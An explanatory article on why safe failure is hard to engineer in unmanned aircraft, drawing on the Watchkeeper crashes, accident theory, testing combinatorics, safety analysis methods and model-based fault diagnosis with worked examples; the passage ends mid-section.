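# Why safe failure is hard to engineer in complex autonomous machines: the case of unmanned aircraft

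## What does it mean for an unmanned aircraft to fail safely?

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. It flies under the control of software, a remote pilot or both. Unmanned aircraft range from camera drones weighing a few hundred grams to aircraft weighing several tonnes, with the wingspan of an airliner. Most civilian ones are either multirotors, which use four or more motor-driven propellers for lift, or fixed-wing aircraft, which fly like ordinary aeroplanes. Operators use them to inspect power lines, survey crops and carry medical samples or parcels, often above people uninvolved in the flight.

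Unmanned aircraft break down, and sometimes they meet weather or radio interference that their designers did not plan for. An aircraft fails safely if it then reaches what engineers call a safe state, a condition it can stay in without endangering anyone. For nearly every unmanned aircraft, this means being on the ground, clear of people, with the motors off. An aircraft in flight has to reach that state using whatever still works.

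### The parts and the control loop

Engineers usually speak of an unmanned aircraft system, which includes the aircraft and its remote control station (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, 2015). In common use, the term also covers the crew and the control link, which is the radio or satellite connection between ground and aircraft. "Lost link" means that this connection has failed. The aircraft carries a battery or fuel, motors, movable control surfaces on any wings, and sensors: gyroscopes and accelerometers for motion, a barometer for height, a compass, and a satellite navigation receiver. The autopilot is the onboard computer and software that turn sensor readings and commands into movements of the motors and control surfaces.

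Patchett and colleagues describe three modes of operation, which differ in how much the person on the ground does. In manual piloting, the operator makes all the key decisions over a fast and reliable link. In supervised operation, the autopilot flies and the operator directs it. In autonomous operation, the operator sets objectives and the software makes most of the significant decisions. A flight can change from manual to autonomous in an instant, because when the link fails, the onboard software has to make the decisions, whichever mode was planned.

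The autopilot repeats a loop of four steps, which are to sense, estimate, decide and act. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) gives almost the same cycle, with "understand" in place of "estimate", as the general pattern of autonomous machines from self-driving cars to underwater vehicles. When a gust rolls a hovering multirotor to the left, its gyroscopes detect the motion. Software combines their readings with those of the other sensors to produce a best estimate of the aircraft's tilt, position and speed. The controller compares this estimate with the flight plan, calculates a correction and speeds up the left-hand propellers. The loop has to run hundreds of times a second because a multirotor has no natural tendency to stay level. If the loop stops, the aircraft tumbles within a second or so. Even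 a controller that works correctly will steer the aircraft the wrong way if the estimate is wrong.

Machine learning software takes its behaviour from training examples instead of written rules. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, autonomous systems usually use it to support both sensing and decisions. On small aircraft, it tends to do jobs such as picking out obstacles or a landing spot in a camera image, while conventional code keeps the aircraft level.

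### Fault and failure

Engineers distinguish faults from failures because either can occur without the other. A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a part, software or data, while a failure is the loss of a function the aircraft needs. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a step between the two, called an error, which is a wrong value or state inside the system. A fault produces an error, and the error becomes a failure only if it affects the service the system delivers.

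A cracked solder joint in a compass is a fault, and it may lie dormant for months. When vibration opens the crack, the heading reading jumps, which puts an error in the autopilot's data. If the estimation software checks the heading against satellite navigation and rejects the bad reading, the error spreads no further. If it does not, the aircraft may no longer hold its position, which is a failure. The same sequence repeats at the level of the whole aircraft, where the failure of a motor is a fault that an aircraft with six propellers may survive.

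A system can also fail when nothing in it is broken. Avižienis and colleagues count a service as failed if it departs from its specification or if the specification did not properly describe what the system was for.

Definitions of failure differ on how long a loss of function must last. In control engineering, IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* reserves the word for a permanent interruption. NASA's draft handbook on fault management (2012) defines failure more loosely, as "unacceptable performance of an intended function". The looser definition suits aircraft better because even a temporary loss can destroy them. A multirotor whose autopilot freezes for five seconds will probably crash before the autopilot recovers.

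### Why stopping works for a train

A fail-safe design goes to a safe state after a failure. Railway signalling is the classic case. Network Rail's *Track circuits explained* (2019) describes how a current runs through the rails of one section to a relay, and a train on that section diverts the current away from the relay. A broken rail, a blown fuse or a stolen cable also interrupts the current, so the system behaves as if a train were there and holds other trains back. Signals turn red automatically when the system detects a problem. In a power cut they go black, which drivers treat as an order to stop, according to Network Rail's *Signals and points failure*. Older mechanical signals relied on gravity. *Fail Safe*, a paper for signal engineers, compares an arm that drops to danger under its own weight with one that needs a rod and counterweight to do so, and judges the second more liable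 to fail because the rod can break. In a lift, an electromagnet holds the brake open against springs, so the springs close the brake if the power fails.

None of these devices needs to identify the fault. They respond to a broken rail and a blown fuse in the same way, the response needs no power, and a stopped train can stay stopped. However, Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, points out in *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) that staff then have to move trains by manual procedures, which control risk less reliably than the equipment does. Signalling can also suffer a "wrong-side" failure, which lets trains run on towards danger, as happened at Clapham Junction in 1988. But the designer of a signal at least has a safe state to aim for, and physical forces will usually move the equipment into it.

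An aircraft has no safe resting state in the air. A fixed-wing aircraft stays up only while it moves fast enough for air to flow over its wings, and a multirotor stays up only while its motors turn at constantly adjusted speeds. Suppose each loses all propulsion at 120 metres, a common legal ceiling for small unmanned aircraft. A fixed-wing aircraft that glides 12 metres forward for each metre it sinks can travel about 1.4 kilometres in still air. At 18 metres per second, it has 80 seconds to find a field, provided the autopilot and control surfaces still work. The multirotor hits the ground in about five seconds, roughly below the point where it lost power.

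In computing, Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-stop system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, and a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. For a train, the two are nearly the same because a stopped train is usually safe. An autopilot that halts without sending wrong commands is fail-stop but not fail-safe, because the aircraft will crash without it.

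Aircraft designers therefore rely on a second approach, fail-operational design, in which the aircraft keeps performing its essential functions after a failure, usually by using backup parts. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues, 2018) describes an autopilot that contains three complete autopilots and a voting mechanism, so that two carry on if one fails. It sold for over $6,000, compared with about $200 for a hobby-grade board with a second set of motion sensors and provision for three power supplies. NASA's nearest term is failure tolerance, which means that a function survives a specified number of independent failure causes of specified types, but not necessarily causes that the designers left out.

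An unmanned aircraft can lose function gradually rather than all at once. Avižienis and colleagues describe a partial failure as one that leaves the system in a degraded mode, with slow, limited or emergency service. An aircraft with six propellers may still fly on five, but with less lift and less control over its heading.

To reach the ground safely, an aircraft has to keep some of its functions going for the whole descent, so a fail-safe aircraft must also be fail-operational for a minute or two. The exception is flight termination, which means ending the flight at once, for instance by cutting the motors. This is nearly always possible, but whether it is safe depends on what is below. Afman and colleagues suggest that an aircraft over a crowd might need wings to glide clear, while one over empty fields might need a kill switch so that it cannot drift into a nearby schoolyard after losing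 its link.

### What changes when the pilot leaves

Regulators wrote the rules for crewed aircraft to protect the people on board. Patchett and colleagues describe the certification scale, which requires failures to be rarer the worse their consequences. A minor failure must occur less than once in a thousand flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. An uncontrolled descent with passengers on board is catastrophic wherever it happens, but if the aircraft is empty, the harm depends on where it lands, since it may only damage crops or may kill a pedestrian. Patchett and colleagues conclude that the existing rule suits unmanned aircraft poorly, because it exists mainly to keep passenger aircraft airborne or land them safely, whereas an unmanned aircraft may be "designed to crash safely".

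Afman and colleagues base their whole argument on this, and propose that designers aim for aircraft that are "safe-to-crash" instead of crash-free. Designers can plan for an unmanned aircraft to ditch in a lake or drop into a ploughed field, which the pilot of a crewed aircraft would do only in desperation. But Afman and colleagues consider only the risk to people and infrastructure on the ground. Patchett and colleagues add the risk to other airspace users, which matters because police and ambulance helicopters also fly low, so a crash is safe only if the whole path down is clear.

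Removing the pilot from the aircraft also removes a way of detecting failures. A pilot in a cockpit can smell an overheating wire, feel a rough engine through the seat and hear the airflow change as the aircraft slows. An unmanned aircraft detects only what its sensors and software were designed to detect, and a remote pilot learns only what the link transmits. Afman and colleagues observe that failures are harder to detect and react to without a pilot aboard. Patchett and colleagues expect a distant operator to struggle to recognise a problem, find the right response and send it in time.

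A less obvious loss is the pilot's judgement, which nobody fully wrote down. In the standard safety analysis, engineers check whether each function of an aircraft might work when it should not, stay idle when it should work, or work incorrectly. As Patchett and colleagues note, the human is not formally part of that process, so the analysis covers little of the decision-making that pilots used to do. Anyone who replaces the pilot with software has to supply that missing judgement.

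### Four tasks against the clock

To fail safely, an aircraft must detect a fault, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out. In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues divide the problem in nearly the same way for spacecraft and rockets. They treat the four tasks as a second control loop around the ordinary one. This second loop checks whether normal control is working and, if not, returns the system to a state that normal control can handle.

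The loop must finish before the effects of a failure spread far enough to do irrevocable damage. NASA calls the time this takes the "time to criticality". Johnson and colleagues describe a race between those effects and the response, and the response time includes all four tasks.

A hypothetical flight shows how little time there can be to respond to a failure. A six-propeller aircraft weighing 12 kilograms is carrying blood samples to a hospital, flying 60 metres above a suburb at 15 metres per second. One cell of its battery starts to fail, and in 90 seconds the battery will no longer deliver enough power to keep the aircraft in the air.

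| Task | What happens | Time taken | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A monitor, the software that watches for trouble, finds the voltage too low and waits to rule out a passing gust | 10 s | 10 s |
| Diagnose | Software checks whether the cause is a cold battery, a faulty voltage sensor or a failing cell | 15 s | 25 s |
| Choose | The hospital is 1,200 metres away, an empty sports field 450 metres; the autopilot selects the field | 2 s | 27 s |
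| Carry out | The aircraft flies to the field (30 s) and descends at 2 metres per second (30 s) | 60 s | 87 s |

It lands with three seconds to spare. The hospital would have needed 110 seconds from the moment of choice, and only 63 were left.

Any of these tasks can go wrong. If the monitor waits 30 seconds instead of 10, the aircraft reaches the field but runs out of power 34 metres above it. The aircraft is wrecked and the samples are lost, but if the field is still empty nobody is hurt, so the flight has still failed safely. If the software wrongly diagnoses a faulty voltage sensor, the aircraft continues towards the hospital and falls from full height, 255 metres short, onto whatever is there. The same crash can follow a correct diagnosis if the autopilot still chooses the hospital because its map does not show the field. Even if every earlier task succeeds, the landing can fail if somebody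 walks onto the grass.

A fault needs to be diagnosed only precisely enough to choose the right response. Johnson and colleagues report that engineers on the Space Launch System, NASA's large rocket, identified over 16,000 ways for parts to fail but could group them into about 1,300 scenarios, because many causes produce the same effect. When the response to a dangerous failure is always to abort, it hardly matters which alarm goes off first. Johnson and colleagues also mention that operators of a nuclear power plant can shut it down if they cannot find the cause of a problem. The aircraft over the suburb has no single response that is safe for every fault. It has to distinguish a failing cell from a faulty sensor, because only the failing cell calls for an immediate landing.

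Johnson and colleagues calculate the effectiveness of the loop by multiplying the probabilities that each task succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. If each of the four succeeds 95 times in 100, the aircraft handles 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, of the failures that its monitors can detect. For it to handle 99 per cent, each task would have to succeed about 99.75 per cent of the time. These figures exclude failures that no monitor on board could detect, even in theory. NASA accepts in its software engineering handbook that engineers cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time, and adds that where recovery is impossible, isolating the fault has to be enough to prevent the catastrophe. On an aircraft with a single battery, isolating a faulty battery would not be enough, because disconnecting it also stops the motors.

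Setting a monitor's alarm threshold closer to normal readings would help with some of this. The monitor would catch more real failures, but it would also raise more false alarms. Johnson and colleagues count these false alarms as new failure scenarios that would not exist without the safety function. For example, on a cold morning a healthy battery's voltage may drop just enough to set off the alarm, and a sound aircraft will then abandon its route and come down on a sports field during a match.

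## Why do these machines fail when every part works as designed?

The medical delivery flight in the example above got into trouble because a battery cell failed. Other unmanned aircraft have crashed with every relevant part working, either because the parts interacted in a way nobody had planned for or because the software correctly carried out a requirement that was wrong. The best-documented cases are two crashes of the British Army's Watchkeeper aircraft, about a year apart. Both times, the onboard computer registered a landing while the aircraft was still flying, then pushed the nose down as it would on a runway.

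### How Watchkeeper lands

Watchkeeper is a surveillance aircraft with a wingspan of nearly 11 metres and a maximum mass of 500 kilograms. Thales UK won the contract to develop it in 2005, and the Army began flying it in 2014, years late. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) gives the fullest public description of the aircraft. It is the report of a panel that investigated the second crash for the Ministry of Defence. The crew on the ground send commands such as "land", and a computer on the aircraft moves the controls.

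That computer has to detect touchdown because it must then lower the nose to press the nose wheel onto the runway. Watchkeeper's forerunner, the Hermes 450, detected touchdown with a mechanical switch on its main landing gear. Some of those switches had failed, and Watchkeeper's use of rough airstrips made damage more likely. Thales therefore removed the switch and had software infer touchdown from the aircraft's motion.

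Landing begins at the connect point, which was about 110 metres above the ground on the day of the second crash. There the computer turns on two laser altimeters, which measure height by bouncing light off the surface below. When they read less than 1 metre, the computer opens a short touchdown window, during which it checks for the jolt and nose drop that follow contact with the runway. It subtracts the rate at which the nose is rising, in degrees per second, from a measure of vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared. If the result exceeds 7 for a tenth of a second, the computer registers a touchdown.

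A falling nose has a negative rate, so subtracting it increases the result. A landing with a jolt of 4 and a nose rate of −4 scores 8 and passes. But an aircraft in mid-air with an acceleration of −4 and a nose rate of −12 also scores 8, so an aircraft can pass without a jolt if its nose drops fast enough.

After a touchdown, the software allows for one bounce and then fixes its state at "on ground". If the aircraft has not begun its landing roll within 2.8 seconds of the first low laser reading, the computer aborts the landing and the aircraft climbs away. This limit is one of 20 conditions that trigger an automatic abort. The crew can disable some of them individually, or all of them with a "master override", which Thales recommended for cases where flying another circuit would put lives at greater risk than landing. The crew can still command an abort themselves.

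### Two landings in mid-air

The first aircraft, WK031, crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reports that its civilian crew cut a training flight short because thunderstorms were forecast. They feared that a wet runway would interfere with the laser altimeters and cause an automatic abort, so they selected the master override.

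The override also makes the computer open the touchdown window at 20 metres instead of 1 if it rejects the laser readings late in an approach. The extra height allows for errors in the satellite height readings. WK031's window opened at 20 metres, and turbulence then caused a motion that passed the touchdown test. The aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet (3 to 5 metres) up when it pitched down and crashed. The crew's equipment showed a completed landing, and they learned of the crash from a radio call.

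WK006 crashed at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire on 2 November 2015, in cloud below 100 feet. Before the first approach, the crew followed their reference cards and disabled the ground-proximity abort. This override was mainly meant to suppress false warnings from cloud beneath the aircraft at the connect point, so the people who provided it knew that cloud could produce false low readings. But it suppressed only the warning, and the same readings could still open the touchdown window.

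On the first approach, the lasers reflected off cloud and read 0.53 and 0.85 metres when the aircraft was more than 300 feet up. The window opened, no motion passed the test, and the time limit triggered an abort. On the second approach, the lasers misread again. The aircraft was above its planned descent path and dropped its nose to reach it, which the computer registered as a touchdown followed by a bounce. The time limit again triggered an abort. The crew saw a "land status timeout" message each time. They discussed it with the officer who had authorised the flight and selected the master override.

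The third approach began with the same false touchdown and bounce, but this time the time limit had no effect. Three and a half seconds after the connect point, at 325 feet, the computer set its state to "on ground". The aircraft then flew a steady approach for 57 seconds. At 136 feet the computer detected that the laser readings were unreliable and rejected them, but it kept the "on ground" state they had helped to set. At 23 feet it started the normal levelling-off before touchdown, which lasted a twentieth of a second because the condition for the next stage was already met. The tail surfaces moved to press the nose wheel onto a runway that was still 7 metres below, and WK006 hit the ground 35 degrees nose-down, without hurting anyone.

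The Defence Safety Authority panel found the laser altimeters serviceable. Two air temperature sensors had failed in flight and the landing radar beside the runway was out of order, but the panel listed neither as a cause. The causes it listed were the cloud, the use of laser height at the connect point and the flawed software logic. Comparing the laser height with barometric or satellite height would have shown an error of about 100 metres, but the computer did not make that comparison at that stage. It applied each written rule as its specification required, and the specification was at fault.

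| | WK031 | WK006 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the master override | Worry about lasers over a wet runway | Two automatic aborts in cloud |
| Touchdown window opened at | 20 metres | About 110 metres |
| Motion that passed as a touchdown | Turbulence | The aircraft's own pitch down to its descent path |
| Height when the nose went down | 3 to 5 metres | 7 metres |

Both accidents involved the master override, a false touchdown and a nose-down command, but their triggers differed enough that a repair that prevented one might not have prevented the other. Comparing laser height with satellite height would have saved WK006 but might not have saved WK031, because an error of a few metres in satellite height would hide the difference between flying and standing on the runway. A working switch on the landing gear would probably have saved both aircraft.

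The Army resumed flying in March 2015, five months after the first crash, with the flawed logic still installed. The *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) came out nine months after the second crash. Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, accepted that the computer had worked "as designed but not as intended". He preferred to call its logic "not fit for purpose", as IBTimes' *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch* reports.

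Two more Watchkeepers crashed in early 2017, WK042 after ice formed in an airspeed probe and WK043 seven weeks later. According to Janes, Garwood's successor Richard Felton criticised Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". In November 2024 the government announced that it would retire the fleet.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents of this kind are inevitable in systems that combine two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that events follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving little room to intervene. By "normal" he meant inevitable, though possibly rare. His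 main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent.

Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each device adds interactions of its own. He also argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are difficult to manage. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, and it is hard for an organisation to provide both. He recommended giving up nuclear power.

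Watchkeeper is a good example of interactive complexity. The laser altimeters served the proximity warning, the touchdown window and the height correction, so a bad reading could affect several functions. The master override, a safety feature for emergencies, also changed the height at which the touchdown window opened. Watchkeeper is a weaker example of tight coupling, because WK006 flew for almost a minute after its state became "on ground". The crew could have aborted at any point in that time, but they did not know that anything was wrong.

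A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run complex and dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, had people check one another's work, encouraged staff to report mistakes, and let the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the records of American nuclear weapons operations. He found a long list of near-accidents that fitted Perrow's view better, even in an organisation with an excellent public record.

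Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a system that has never had an accident may still have one. Long-term trends count against its most pessimistic reading. In *Safer Complex Systems*, McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) found that good management and regulation had steadily reduced accident and death rates in some industries, but they warned that the complexity of systems was growing faster than engineering methods could cope with.

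In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues argue that both camps confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it does not cause harm. WK006's computer was reliable in this sense, since it applied the same rules on all three approaches, and making it more reliable would only have made the crash more certain.

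They criticise Perrow for vague categories and for treating redundancy, the use of duplicate parts, as engineers' main answer to accidents, when designers can also remove dangerous interactions altogether. They also argue that good habits don't fully explain the Berkeley group's success stories. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made the system less tightly coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a problem in one place has time to die out.

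In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A system has constraints that it must never break, such as "the aircraft must not lower its nose for the runway while it is flying". Controllers enforce these constraints, and each relies on a model of what it controls. Accidents happen when control is inadequate, often because the model no longer matches reality. WK006's model recorded the aircraft as "on ground" when it was at 325 feet. Companies, armed forces and regulators are controllers too. They knew from WK031 that the software could break this constraint, and they allowed flying to resume before anyone had changed the software.

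Critics can fairly object that almost any accident looks like the result of a missing constraint afterwards. Leveson's theory also doesn't give the probability of an accident or a way to show that a list of constraints is complete. But it is more practical for engineers than Perrow's theory, which suggests that Watchkeeper was a risky kind of machine. Engineers using Leveson's theory would examine the rule that set the state to "on ground" and ask what other conditions it should have required.

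### How many combinations can testers cover?

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Suppose that each of Watchkeeper's 20 automatic abort conditions is either present or absent. There are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs of conditions and 20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6 = 1,140 groups of three, but 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations in all. At ten minutes per approach, flying one approach for each combination would take about 20 years without a break.

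Covering all the pairs is surprisingly cheap. Testers have covered a pair once they have seen all four of its settings: both conditions present, both absent, and each present without the other. Every test run sets all 20 conditions, so it exercises one setting of all 190 pairs at once. Eight well-chosen runs are enough:

- In run 1, every condition is present.
- In the remaining seven runs, each condition is present exactly three times, and no two conditions have the same three runs. There are 35 ways to choose three runs out of seven, which is more than enough for 20 conditions.

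Any two conditions are then both present in run 1. Because their sets of three runs differ, each is present at least once without the other. Together they appear in at most six of the seven runs, so at least one run has neither. A known construction covers every group of three conditions in 18 runs.

Most software failures seem to need only a few conditions to occur together. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions triggered most of the failures, and none needed more than six.

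Testers can combine conditions efficiently only after somebody has thought to list them. The WK006 crash needed cloud below the connect point, a sharp drop of the nose and the master override. None of these was among the original 20 conditions, which were the problems the designers had foreseen. Adding them would make 23, and a couple of dozen simulated approaches could then cover every group of three, including the combination that caused the crash.

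Counting each condition as present or absent also leaves out degree and timing. On WK006's first approach, the cloud was there and the window opened, but there was no false touchdown. For that to happen, the nose also had to drop fast enough during the 2.8 seconds the window was open. Testing ten different moments for the nose to drop would take ten times as many runs. Flying more hours and waiting for problems to appear also has severe limits.

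### Three ways to analyse one landing function

Safety engineers therefore try to find dangerous combinations by reasoning, before any test. Three widely used methods would treat the Watchkeeper function that detects touchdown and then lowers the nose quite differently.

In failure modes and effects analysis, an engineer lists every part, each way it can fail, and how each failure would affect the aircraft. A laser altimeter, for example, might give no reading, stick at one value, read too high or read too low. Under "reads too low", a careful analyst would write that the touchdown window could open early, and probably that the time limit would then abort the landing. That entry would be correct, as WK006's first two approaches showed. But analysts using this method usually consider one failure at a time, so they would not examine what happens when the crew have disabled the time limit. They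 might also leave out cloud, because a laser that reflects off cloud has not failed.

A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. The engineer puts the event to avoid at the top, here "nose-down command while airborne", and writes its possible causes below, joining them with AND if all are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. For WK006, the relevant branch uses AND to join a false low reading, a sharp drop of the nose and the master override. This branch records a combination that the parts list would not show, and engineers can use it to calculate the probability of that combination.

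Suppose cloud lies under the connect point on 1 approach in 20, the nose drops sharply on 1 in 2, and crews use the master override on 1 in 50. If these events are independent, the accident happens once in 20 × 2 × 50 = 2,000 approaches. But crews select the override because cloud has made the aircraft abort. If they use it on half of all cloudy approaches, the accident happens once in 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 approaches, or 25 times as often. A fault tree can include this dependence only if the engineer notices it, just as it contains only the causes that somebody added.

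Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the harm to prevent and a diagram of who or what controls what. The engineer then asks how each command could be dangerous if the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. For Watchkeeper's nose-down command, the engineer would almost immediately list "given while the aircraft is flying". The engineer then asks why the computer might do this even though every part is working. That leads to the computer's "on ground" state and the measurements behind it, and then to a new requirement, such as that the computer must cancel the state if another sensor shows the aircraft to be well above the runway.

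STPA is the method most likely to have exposed the flaw, because the analysis does not have to start from a broken part. It also covers people, so an analyst would have to consider why a crew might select the master override and what the override would disable. But the analyst would still have had to think of cloud, or have some other reason to distrust the lasers. STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, and on a large aircraft it produces long lists that engineers have to rank by judgement. They can use a fault tree to help with the ranking and a parts list to identify ordinary breakdowns.

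### Two losses with thinner public records

More recent crashes show similar patterns, but investigators have published far less about them. On 4 August 2025 the S5M-001, a test aircraft built by ARC Aerosystems, crashed at Finmere Airfield in Buckinghamshire 23 seconds into a flight. The British government's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) reports that the aircraft was changing from hover to forward flight when it pitched up and rolled right. The autopilot did not track the change in pitch well enough to correct it within the normal range of motor commands. It sent an "out-of-range" command to one of the pitch-control motors, which shut down. The shutdown triggered a similar effect on another motor, and the aircraft hit the ground upside down.

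One shutdown could lead to the next, because the aircraft tilts further with a motor gone and the autopilot then commands still more thrust from the remaining motors. A motor controller that shuts down when it receives an impossible command may be working as its designer intended, since the command could be corrupt and the motor could overheat. It is also reasonable for an autopilot to command a large correction for a large error. Together, these two responses can remove thrust when the aircraft needs it most. If the autopilot had limited its command to the motor's maximum, the aircraft would have had less control than it needed but might have kept all its motors running.

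The published entry does not establish whether the motor controller shut down by design. It is a single paragraph in a list of occurrences that the AAIB did not investigate in depth. Such entries are based wholly or largely on what the aircraft's commander reported, and the AAIB warns that it cannot guarantee their accuracy.

The YFQ-42A is a much larger machine, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters. One crashed at the company's airport in California on 6 April 2026, shortly after take-off. Nobody was injured, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point about which it balances.

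The autopilot's design suggests why such an error could be so serious. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, described it as a new "non-linear inversion" type for hard manoeuvres. This kind of autopilot uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backwards from the required motion to the control movements that should produce it, so an error in the model carries directly into the commands. If the software places the centre of gravity of a four-tonne aircraft 10 centimetres from its true position, the effect on balance is the same as 100 kilograms of unrecorded cargo 4 metres from the true centre of gravity. The controls may then move too far or too little, even though every sensor and motor works properly.

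Alexander contrasted the new autopilot's roughly 43 flights with the nearly 700,000 flown with the company's standard one. The standard autopilot's flights were on aircraft that fly long, gentle missions, and they could not reveal an error in different software for a different kind of flying.

The explanation of the cause comes from the manufacturer. The Air Force took part in the review and cleared the aircraft to fly again in May after a software change. But its programme head, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, quoted in Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*, defends accepting risk in testing and gives no technical account of the crash. Neither the company's release nor Alexander's interview explains where the wrong figures came from. A mistake in the code, a wrong entry before take-off or a requirement that overlooked some way of loading the aircraft could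 each produce the same miscalculation, and each would need a different fix.

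## Why is the cause of a failure so hard to find?

The YFQ-42A's autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's balance, and at least three mistakes could explain why. Many other failures also have several possible explanations. In flight, the software may have only seconds to identify the right one using the sensors on board. After a crash, investigators have months, but they often lack the recording or broken part that would show which explanation is right.

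### Comparing the aircraft with a model

Engineers use the term "fault detection and isolation" for noticing a failure in flight and finding the part responsible. An aircraft could do both by carrying several copies of each sensor and comparing their readings, but the copies add weight and cost. For small aircraft, Venkataraman, Bauer and colleagues describe an alternative that compares the readings with a mathematical model and needs no extra hardware.

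The model uses the autopilot's commands to the motors and control surfaces to predict what each sensor should read. Software subtracts the prediction from the actual reading, and engineers call the difference a residual. If the model predicts a turn of 5 degrees per second and the gyroscope reads 12, the residual is 7 degrees per second. In a healthy aircraft, residuals stay close to zero but rarely equal it, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. The monitor raises an alarm when a residual passes a threshold.

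The threshold is hard to choose. Suppose noise scatters the gyroscope residual around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree per second, and the monitor makes 100 independent checks a second. With a threshold of 3 degrees per second, noise alone sets off an alarm about every four seconds. With a threshold of 5, this happens about every five hours, but a gyroscope with a constant error of 1 degree per second would take more than five minutes, on average, to set off the alarm. If nothing else corrected the heading, it would be wrong by over 300 degrees by then.

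A single large residual rarely identifies the cause. The pattern across several residuals can, because each fault disturbs some comparisons and leaves others alone. To explain an unexpected turn, a monitor might make three comparisons:

| Cause | Gyroscope and model | Compass and model | Motor speed and command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak motor | Differ | Differ | Differ |
| Drifting gyroscope | Differ | Agree | Agree |
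| Faulty compass | Agree | Differ | Agree |
| Chipped propeller | Differ | Differ | Agree |
| Gust of wind | Differ | Differ | Agree |

A chipped propeller and a gust produce the same pattern, in which the aircraft is actually turning while the motor runs at the commanded speed. The monitor can tell them apart only by waiting to see whether the pattern persists after a gust would have passed.

### Two explanations for one turn

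Real readings also don't always clearly agree or differ. A cheaper aircraft might have no motor speed sensor, and its gyroscope might report a turn that nobody commanded. If a motor on this type of aircraft weakens enough to cause such a turn once in 1,000 flight hours, and a gyroscope drifts enough to report a false one once in 5,000, then a weak motor is five times as likely as a drifting gyroscope before the software checks any other evidence.

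The compass, however, shows a steady heading. If the gyroscope is drifting, the aircraft is still flying straight, and the compass will show this nine times in ten. If a motor is weak, the aircraft really is turning, and the compass will show a steady heading only one time in ten, perhaps because magnetic fields from the motors are disturbing it. Multiplying the starting odds by these probabilities gives the new odds:

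- For a weak motor, 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.
- For a drifting gyroscope, 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

The two numbers add up to 1.4, so the probability of a weak motor is 0.5 ÷ 1.4, or 36 per cent, and the probability of a drifting gyroscope is 64 per cent. After one compass reading, the gyroscope has replaced the motor as the more likely cause, but the cause is still far from certain.

The two causes require opposite responses. The autopilot must counteract the turn if a motor is weak, but it must ignore the gyroscope if the gyroscope is drifting, because correcting a turn that isn't happening creates a real one.

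The diagnosis also depends on failure rates, which are hard to know for a new type of aircraft. If gyroscopes drift once in 10,000 hours instead of 5,000, the starting odds are 10 to 1 in favour of a weak motor, and after the same compass reading a weak motor is still the more likely cause, by 53 per cent to 47. In the original example, a second compass that also showed a steady heading would raise the probability of a drifting gyroscope to 94 per cent, but only if the two compasses go wrong independently. If the same magnetic field disturbs both, the second adds almost no information.

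The likelier cause is not always the right one to act on. Suppose that ignoring a real turn leads to a crash half the time, correcting a false one leads to a crash one time in ten, and the right response always works. If the chance that the turn is real is 0.36, ignoring the gyroscope carries a crash risk of 0.36 × 0.5, or 18 per cent, while trusting it carries a risk of 0.64 × 0.1, or about 6 per cent. The autopilot should therefore respond as though the motor were weak, even though it is probably fine.

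### Hidden faults and misleading alarms

The autopilot's feedback control makes some faults harder to detect because it counteracts their effects, just as it counteracts a gust of wind. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which applies three detection methods to a helicopter model, notes this problem.

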